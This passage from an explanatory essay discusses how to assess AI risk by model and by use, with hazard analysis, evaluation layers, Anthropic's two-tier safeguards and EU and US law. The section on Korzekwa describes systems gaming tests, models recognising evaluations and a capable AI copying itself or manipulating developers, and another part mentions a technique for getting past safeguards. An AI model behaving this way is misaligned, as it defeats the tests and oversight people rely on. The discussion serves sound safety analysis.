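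The way an assessor divides up hazards can also change the rating. If inventions occur in 0.5% of notes and some could be fatal, a single entry for all of them might be rated 1C, which means stop. If only 1 invention in 100 concerns a medicine's dose, a separate entry for false doses would have a probability of 0.005% and a rating of 1D, which allows managers to accept the risk. The clinic could therefore avoid stopping by splitting up the hazard, without making any patient safer.

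Cox concludes that people should use these tables with caution and explain the judgements behind them. A table can still help a team sort a long list of hazards and show who has to approve each one. The clinic could reduce the problems by recording the estimated rate and number of patients beside each rating, and comparing those figures when it decides what to fix first.

### Failures that a list of hazards can miss

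A team may also leave a hazard off its list because no single part of the system is at fault. Suppose the clinic's software highlights the passages with the lowest confidence scores, and busy doctors read only those. To protect privacy, the records system deletes each recording as soon as a doctor signs the note. If the software invents a sentence without highlighting it, the sentence goes into the patient's record, and nobody can check it against the recording later. Both features work as designed, so reviewing them separately might not reveal the hazard.

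*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for this kind of problem. Leveson (2026) says in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Khlaaf considers STPA or similar techniques necessary in addition to a hazard analysis, because complex interactions between parts of a system can produce new behaviour.

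For the clinic, an STPA would have four steps:

1. The team decides which losses to prevent, such as injury to a patient, and which hazards could lead to them. It turns each hazard into a constraint. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine learning, gives the example that a system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does.
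2. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process. The doctor controls what goes into the record by signing the note, for instance, and the records system controls how long the recording exists.
3. For each of these actions, the team considers what would happen if somebody failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Deleting the recording is unsafe if nobody has compared the whole note with it.
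4. The team works out how each unsafe action could happen and changes the system to prevent it. The clinic might keep recordings for a month and ask doctors to check some passages that the software did not highlight.

The team repeats the analysis after changing the system, because a new control can create new hazards. For example, keeping recordings for longer gives a thief more private information to steal.

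*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help engineers analyse hazards. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem, because both come from the software and procedures around it.

STPA does not give a probability, so the clinic would still need to measure its error rate. It also takes a lot of expert work, and engineers use it mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. A podcast company would probably not need it to check its captions. For the clinic, even a simple diagram of who checks each note and when the recording is deleted could reveal a hazard that would not show up in thousands of test transcripts.

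## Whether risk should be assessed by use or by model

The clinic's analysis starts with its doctors, patients and records system, whereas companies that build general-purpose models mostly start with the model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call these approaches downstream and upstream safety. Their examples of upstream safety include a Google DeepMind framework that sets "critical capability levels", beyond which a model may pose a higher risk unless the company adds protections. The levels cover a model's ability to acquire resources to run more copies of itself, help people develop biological weapons, automate cyberattacks and speed up AI research. A company can test for all four abilities in a *model-level evaluation*, which doesn't involve any particular product, user or setting.

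Some safety engineers object that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what it is for.

### The argument for assessing each use

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk is the probability of a hazard leading to harm, together with the severity of that harm.
2. Both the probability and the severity depend on how people use the system.
3. A test of the model alone therefore fixes neither.
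4. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all at once.
5. So each use needs its own assessment.

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot whose risks depend on where it is used. A test of the robot's strength would give the same result in a care home and in a factory, but the risks differ. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

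Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, defend the next two premises with Khlaaf's earlier comparison to aircraft certification. Authorities have no standard test for vehicles in general, because the requirements and the acceptable risk depend on where a vehicle operates. They conclude that a model's scores on puzzles and other general tasks are weak evidence of how it would perform in a setting such as military command and control. They also argue that trying to assess "general" safety would make assessment intractable.

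Car engineers have faced this difficulty, because one of their standards lets them analyse a part "out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that could be used in several layouts: one motor for each wheel, one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or one or two driving only the rear wheels. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor has layouts.

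But the standard allows engineers to analyse a part separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify engines as well as aircraft. A certified engine can go into several aircraft designs, but each design still needs its own approval. The aircraft comparison therefore supports testing the model and then assessing each use.

Even if the premises are all true, they show only that assessing each use is necessary, not that it is enough or that developers can skip testing the model. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety methods to capability tests can be constructive, though they do not think such tests identify hazards in the engineering sense.

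### Phishing emails and other misuse

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) also argue, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that safety depends mostly on context, but their main concern is people who misuse a model on purpose. Suppose someone asks a model for an email telling a colleague that a project deadline is close and that they need to open a link. The email is ordinary office work if the link leads to the project's files, but it is *phishing* if the link leads to a page that steals passwords. The model receives the request but not the web page, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. A developer could be sure of preventing phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

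The same problem arises with disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and somebody could then put those summaries in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information.

They recommend putting most defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also want testers to build realistic attacks with new models to give defenders early warning. They argue that outsiders should lead this work, because a developer who discovered a powerful attack might be unable to prevent it and would have to admit releasing the model anyway.

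This is a good argument against relying on a model to refuse, but a weaker one for use-case analysis, because a criminal who plans to send phishing emails will not do a hazard analysis first. A company can assess how well its own staff and email system would cope with phishing, but that is an assessment of a target and would be much the same whichever model the criminal used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think their claim applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other failures. They leave out harm to people who rely too much on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense for that kind of harm. Their essay therefore does little to show that the lease app needs its own assessment. Better support comes from evidence that error rates change with the inputs and that users can lose correct answers a model has given them.

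### What a test of the model can settle

Some outputs are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally made a third, for intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether somebody consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile because it inconveniences users much less than blocking all emails would.

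Replying to the essay, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His argument is about where to reduce a risk, which can differ from where to measure it. For example, the clinic might discover from its own recordings that its software invents sentences during long pauses, but the best remedy might be for the developer to retrain the model.

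A model-level test can also put an upper limit on some risks. Suppose a certain harm can happen only if the model gives useful help with a dangerous task and somebody then carries the task out. For each attempt to get help,

probability of harm = P(model helps) × P(harm, if the model helps)

The probability that the model's help leads to harm depends on the use, but it cannot be more than 1. So if the model helps in at most 1 in 100,000 attempts, however people use it, the probability of harm through this route is also at most 1 in 100,000 per attempt. A worrying test result is less informative, because if the model helps in half of all attempts, the probability of harm could be anything from zero to one half, and only the details of the use can narrow that range.

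So a test of the model alone can sometimes show that a risk is low, which is an exception to the third premise. McDermid and colleagues call such safety arguments *inability* arguments, because they claim that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. They question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. Testers may also miss an ability that a more skilled attacker would find. The argument also holds only while the model lacks the ability. For example, the Codex team's low risk rating for help with weapons relied on limits that later models do not have.

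Other dangers come with the model however people use it. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's filters and for any purpose. Someone assessing a film-review app built on that model would have no reason to consider theft. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of weights to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Engineers analyse such events separately because one failure can have consequences far beyond the part that failed.

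### Failures that many uses share

A use-case analysis can also miss how failures in different places are related. If 1,000 clinics use transcription software built on the same model, each can correctly estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year without knowing whether many clinics would fail at once.

If 1,000 clinics use the same model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per year, the average is one failure per year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more clinics failing in the same year is roughly 1 in 10 million. If every failure would come from a single fault in the shared model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 1,000 clinics fail together. Each clinic's own assessment would be identical in both cases, so only someone looking at the model and all its users could tell them apart.

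Safety engineers call this a *common mode failure*. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish *individual risk*, the yearly probability that a particular person dies, from *societal risk*, the probability of a single event that kills many people. They trace this distinction to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. If the failures at the clinics were fatal, the shared fault would greatly increase the societal risk and leave the individual risk unchanged.

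Using a second model to check the first may not help much. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Suppose a clinic's software invents a sentence in 2% of notes. An independent checker that misses a tenth of these errors would leave them in 0.2% of notes, but a checker with similar weaknesses that misses half would leave them in 1%.

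As another example, suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject 0.1% of suitable applicants (0.1³). If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three will reject the same 10%. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many applicants are rejected by all three.

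Harms can add up even when they have different causes. Suppose 5,000 companies use a model to advise customers, and each expects its use to cause one death in 1,000 years. Each company might reasonably accept that risk, but together they would cause about five deaths a year. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) write that some effects are too small to detect in individual users and become clear only across a society. They also warn that if many people write and research with the same few systems, knowledge and creative work may become more uniform.

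A regulator could partly address this problem by collecting the companies' assessments and adding up the expected harms. It would also need to know which model each company uses, because the total would not show whether a fault in one model affects several companies.

### Harm before release and tests that a model can recognise

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) raises a more basic objection. In the product safety model, a company builds something, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa gives two reasons why this model is inadequate for advanced AI, although it may be useful alongside other measures.

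Tests of a finished AI system do not reliably show how it will behave after release. In one of Korzekwa's examples, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another, a researcher tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment and removing any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test, so they survived and reproduced quickly elsewhere.

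These were small, old systems, but language models can also recognise tests. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests, though it did so much less often when the tests replayed real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it.

This reason does not favour assessing the model over assessing the use. Developers' model-level tests often resemble real use less than a trial in a clinic would, so a model may more easily distinguish them from real use. If Korzekwa is right, both kinds of assessment need support from measures that still work when a test result is wrong, such as limits on what the system can do.

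Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI system could do serious harm before anyone releases it. A sufficiently capable system might copy itself to other computers, exploit a weakness in its software or manipulate the people developing it. Korzekwa says it is hard to tell whether a given system would try this, but points to programs that have already found unintended ways to reach a goal, such as one that exploited a bug in a video game to gain nearly a million points.

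An assessment that begins when a customer chooses a use would come too late to prevent such harm. One reply is that testing a model in a laboratory is itself a use, with its own users, equipment and hazards, and that the developer can assess this use before training begins. This works as long as the developer can keep the system within the laboratory. Korzekwa's deeper concern is that a dangerous AI system might gain influence that nobody gave it, whereas product safety prevents harm by giving influence only to systems that have passed their tests. If a system did gain such influence, any use-case analysis that assumed it would stay within the limits of its use would be wrong, including an analysis of laboratory testing.

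### Uses that nobody listed

A developer cannot list every future use of a general-purpose model. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers imagine likely uses and trace the steps a person would take in each, starting with the uses that could do the most harm. They say this is a way to find possible risks early, but that it cannot replace assessing actual use or monitoring after release.

The large number of uses is also a problem for the conclusion that each needs its own assessment. If a model has 10,000 uses and a proper assessment takes two people a month, assessing them all would take 20,000 person-months. Assessors would have to group similar uses and spend most of their time on the dangerous ones. They could also reuse evidence about the model, since the developer's tests for invented text would be relevant to every transcription service built on it.

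An *agent* carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, which makes it harder to say what the use is. Suppose the housing charity asks an agent to get a tenant's deposit back. The agent might summarise the lease, look up the law, write to the landlord, search the tenant's emails for evidence and pay a fee to file a claim. The charity may have assessed lease summaries, but it did not decide in advance that the agent would read private emails or spend money.

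The charity can assess what the agent is able to do instead of trying to predict every task. It might let the agent read only the lease and the letters about the deposit, require a staff member to approve every message, and block payments. These limits would hold whichever steps the agent chose, as long as the software enforced them and the agent could not get around them.

Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. An agent may need to read a tenant's file and send messages to do its job, but with both permissions it could send the file to the landlord. With ten tools, there are 45 pairs, and 1,000 sequences of three actions if the agent can reuse tools. The charity could not examine every long sequence, but it could remove tools to reduce the number of sequences, and it could add checks on actions that are hard to undo.

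It also needs to reassess the agent when the use changes, whether through a new tool, a new group of users, a new model or a request outside the system's operational design domain. Logs of what the agent does can help reveal these changes, such as tenants starting to ask about debts or evictions. This approach depends on noticing a change before it does much harm, so it suits gradual changes and recoverable losses better than a single disastrous action.

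### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose assessing both the model and its use, by evaluating an AI system at three layers. *Capability* evaluation covers the system and its technical parts, including its training data and filters. *Human interaction* evaluation covers what happens when people use the system. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Each layer adds context to the one before, but evaluators can work on all of them at the same time.

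The first layer can show how often a system produces false information. Whether anyone believes it depends on the person and on how the product presents it. It may also damage public trust, depending partly on whether a country has reliable sources to correct it. The table applies the layers to the lease app.

| Layer | Question about the lease app | Who is best placed to answer | What the answer leaves open |
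|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model give the wrong notice period? | The model's developer | Whether tenants rely on the summary |
| Human interaction | Do tenants understand the summary and check it against the lease? | The app's developer | What happens when most tenants use such apps |
| Systemic impact | Do more tenants across the country lose money or stop seeking advice? | Governments and tenants' groups | Which app or model caused the change |

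A test at one layer can answer a question about that layer without establishing the overall risk. In the trial of medical advice, the models working alone did far better than the people using them, which only a test with people could reveal. But such a trial cannot show how doctors' waiting times would change if half the country used a chatbot before seeing a doctor.

The wider effects are the hardest to measure, because many other things change at once and some effects appear only after release, when it may be too late to prevent the harm. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, few examined human interaction or systemic impact, and three-quarters covered only text.

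Someone still has to combine the results into a decision. McDermid and colleagues suggest using a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Their safety case would have separate parts for the general-purpose model, any version adapted to a purpose, the wider system and the ethical trade-offs. The clinic could then include in its safety case the developer's tests, its own tests on patients' recordings and evidence that doctors correct the notes.

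An assessor can turn a general weakness of the model into specific questions about the use. McDermid and colleagues do this with distribution shift for a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. They ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Model-level research suggests that language models tend to drift towards common wording, so an assessor of the lease app can ask how it handles unusual notice periods and test it on leases to find out.

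### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic combines the two approaches when it releases its most capable models. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

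Anthropic based its decision to add safeguards on an assessment of the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the model's abilities are advanced enough that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Anthropic's tests of the 5.2 models covered biological threats, cybersecurity and agent safety, among other subjects, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Access to Mythos then depends on the user and the purpose.

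The safeguards barely affect some scores. On a benchmark of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic reports only the Mythos scores for two cybersecurity benchmarks and one on protein design, so a company that wants to use Fable for security work cannot tell from those results how well Fable would do, even though the two contain the same model.

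Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, in June, it released a public version with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that, under these safeguards, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered queries that touched on certain subjects. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that some of the queries were harmless.

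Many of the interrupted sessions were probably harmless. If the safeguards act in 4% of sessions and 1 session in 10,000 is malicious, at least 399 of every 400 sessions they interrupt are harmless. A company can tolerate more false alarms if each one does little damage, and an answer from a weaker model is usually better than no answer, but a biologist who needs the stronger model still loses something. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to block work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm.

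Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this problem in 2024. They argued that most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern biology in general, so the only way to ensure that a model never helps one is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's verification programmes partly address this by giving the company information about the user that a single question does not contain. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring much easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account together.

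Because Fable and Mythos share a model, a person who gets past Fable's safeguards may gain access to abilities that Anthropic meant only for approved users. A technique for doing so led the US government to impose export controls on the 5.0 models. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the models returned in July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic might suspend the account before then, but it still has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards.

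These arrangements deal with a few severe kinds of misuse. They do not show that Fable is suitable for summarising leases or writing medical notes. A filter for cyberattacks, for example, would not catch a wrong notice period in a lease summary. Approval for Mythos also covers more than a single use case. A verified laboratory could use the model to design a protein, plan an experiment or write instructions for handling chemicals, and each of these could go wrong in a different way.

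### Whether average human performance is safe enough

Both kinds of assessment need a standard for how much risk is acceptable. One proposal is to accept an AI system if it does at least as well as an average person doing the same job. If software made half as many serious mistakes as the people who now write a clinic's medical notes, rejecting it for being imperfect would leave patients worse off.

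Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, particularly military ones. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system may do while being used for its purpose, which comparing its performance with people's does not measure. AI systems also fail in different and less predictable ways than people. If a tired typist misspells a medicine, the doctor will probably notice, but software that invents a plausible illness could do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

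The standard would also be weaker than existing safety requirements in some industries. Engineers use *safety integrity levels* to specify how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. At the strictest level, it may fail no more than once in 10,000 times. If an average person failed once in 100 times, a system that matched that person would fail 100 times as often as this level allows.

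An average can also hide who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose people make errors in 2% of all patients' notes, and software doubles that rate for the 10% of patients whose speech was affected by a stroke but halves it for everyone else. The software's overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 1.3%, which is lower than the human rate despite the harm to that 10%.

These objections show that average performance is not a sufficient standard, but the comparison is still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it. A clinic would compare the harm from its software with the harm from its present way of writing notes, both overall and for each group of patients. Without the lease app, a tenant might ask an adviser or a friend, or sign without reading anything. The comparison has to be based on the particular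 use, because the same app could help a tenant who would not have read the lease and harm one who would have asked an adviser.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to letting AI companies choose the acceptable level of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society's representatives should decide what level to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 0.1. Testing a reactor or a language model cannot determine which of these levels a society should accept.

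## Intended purpose in law

Lawmakers have already decided how much risk to accept from many ordinary products, and their laws usually begin with what a product is for. A company that makes stepladders can test one with the weight of a heavy adult, because the ladder is for one person to stand on. The company can use this *intended purpose* to identify the hazards it should consider, and a regulator can use it as a standard. It also helps divide responsibility. The manufacturer is probably at fault if the ladder collapses under someone changing a light bulb, but a builder who lays it across a gap as a bridge may be at fault if it collapses there.

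A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that the European Union took the concept of intended purpose from product safety law, and that it fits awkwardly with products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) criticised the draft law for relying on the concept so heavily. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose and risk class of agents can be harder to discern.

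### Definitions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose.

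*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For the stepladder, this would include standing on the top step.

The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under this definition, the performance of a chatbot with no particular purpose is undefined until someone specifies a use.

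A system is *high-risk* if it is one of certain kinds of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and sorting CVs.

The housing charity's lease app is probably not on the list. In that case, the high-risk rules would not apply to it, even if it often got the notice period wrong. The Commission can add uses to the list, and the Act requires it to review the list every year.

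### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot to businesses, and a supermarket chain instructs it to read CVs and rank applicants. Recruitment is on the list, so this is a high-risk use. The use remains high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not change what a system is for.

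Either company could be the provider of the ranking system. Under the rules on shared responsibility, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The rules explicitly include general-purpose systems.

But the chatbot may have been high-risk from the start. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a supplier presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its uses or exclude high-risk ones, the intended purpose includes the high-risk uses too, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. The supplier is then the provider, and the supermarket is only a deployer.

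| How the supplier describes the chatbot | Provider of the ranking system | What the supplier must give the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| As an assistant for any office work | Supplier | Instructions for use, including known limitations |
| As a tool for answering customers' emails, without ruling out high-risk changes | Supermarket | Technical documents, known failures and access for testing |
| As a general assistant that nobody may turn into a high-risk system, stated clearly in all its materials | Supermarket | Nothing under the rule for changed purposes |

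The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. This describes the last two rows well but is harder to reconcile with the first row or with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention.

A company could become a provider by accident, under rules that a lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters calls a potential "massive time bomb". *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the hypothetical example of Microsoft forbidding customers to use Copilot to filter job applications, and a customer's employee doing it anyway. That would change the system's purpose for the employer, which might not know that it had taken on a provider's duties.

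### What the supermarket would have to assess

If the supermarket is the provider, Article 9 of the Act requires it to identify the risks to people's health, safety and rights when the system ranks applicants as planned. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as store managers reading only the top ten CVs despite instructions to read them all. The supermarket must test the system against measures and thresholds that it sets in advance to suit the system's purpose. It must also document the results, design the system so that people can oversee it, and declare that the system meets the Act's requirements.

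A deployer has less to do. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell workers and applicants about it. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft form for this assessment in November 2026. A supermarket would probably not need to complete the form, but a city council that used the same chatbot to rank applicants would.

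The supermarket and the supplier each have information that the other lacks. The supermarket knows the job and has the CVs, so it can submit the same CV with and without a two-year career break and check whether the break lowers the applicant's rank. It does not know what text the model was trained on, which weaknesses the supplier has found, or when the supplier will replace the model.

To check whether the system disadvantages disabled applicants, the supermarket would also need to know which applicants are disabled. Data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to let more companies use this information to find and correct bias. They may use it only when other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

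In the last row of the table, the supermarket has the full duties of a provider, but the supplier does not have to hand over its documents, because it said clearly that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This is fair to a supplier whose customer ignored its terms, but the applicants' protection then depends on an assessment by the supermarket, the company that knows least about the model.

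Two other rules may fill part of the gap. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build systems on it information about its abilities and limits. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will receive. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes this rule as covering suppliers of inputs as well as operators of high-risk systems. The text does not explain how the rule applies to a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses. Such a supplier could presumably refuse to sign and tell the supermarket to stop.

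### Duties that come with the model

The Commission's 2021 proposal was based on the risks of AI systems. The briefing *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. As a result, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also keep technical documentation, although some open models are exempt. The most capable models count as having *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Under a recital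 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems, so a developer that sells its own chatbot can have both sets of duties.

The supermarket would not become the developer of a new model just by adapting one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the supermarket trained a trillion-parameter model further on 10,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the total would be

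6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10⁷ = 1.2 × 10²⁰

If the original training took 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than 250,000 times the number used in the extra training. Yet that extra training could substantially change how the system ranks people. The threshold identifies companies that have in effect made a new model, but it is little help in judging whether the old test results still apply.

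### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties for high-risk systems apply to the supermarket yet. The Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, shortly before the first were due to take effect. It also postponed the rule that a company becomes the provider of a system when it changes the system's purpose.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
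| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | In force since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
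| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, including recruitment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The Omnibus also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and now requires them to take measures to support that learning.

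If the ranking system is in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Replacing the model might count as such a change. A public authority has to comply by August 2030 even without one. Meanwhile, laws on discrimination and data protection apply to the supermarket's use of the chatbot, as they would to any other way of choosing staff.

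### Medical software in the United States

US medical device law also depends on intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A general chatbot sold without medical claims can therefore fall outside the device rules. If another company builds an app on the same model and advertises it as detecting skin cancer, that app is a device and will normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

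A general chatbot that these rules don't cover can still give dangerous medical advice, as one model did about a brain bleed in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The advice would be just as dangerous whether or not the supplier made medical claims in its advertising.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals from the medical device rules, if they can review the reasons for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, to say that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some products that offer a doctor only one recommendation, where only one option was clinically appropriate.

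The FDA applies the same test of intended use to products with generative models. It held public meetings of its advisers on such products in November 2024 and November 2025. The second meeting focused on mental health, and at that time the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health use. The open-ended output of these models is a problem for a regulator that approves specific uses, because a chatbot for mild anxiety may also answer questions about changing a dose of medicine.

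The clinic's transcription software shows another limit of the test. If the supplier sells it only for writing up appointments, it is probably not a medical device, even though it could invent an illness in the notes that leads to the wrong treatment. The clinic would still have good reason to do its own hazard analysis.

### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies based on how a model is trained, covering developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help from the model with certain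 weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

When developers release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Their other duties do not depend on what they publish. For example, they must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

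New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

Neither law would help the supermarket's applicants. Unfair rankings could keep thousands of people from getting jobs without coming close to the definition of a catastrophe. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the laws also exclude deaths caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice in separate conversations, however many people die. Both states leave almost all ordinary uses to other laws.

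### Whether a supplier can limit how customers use its model

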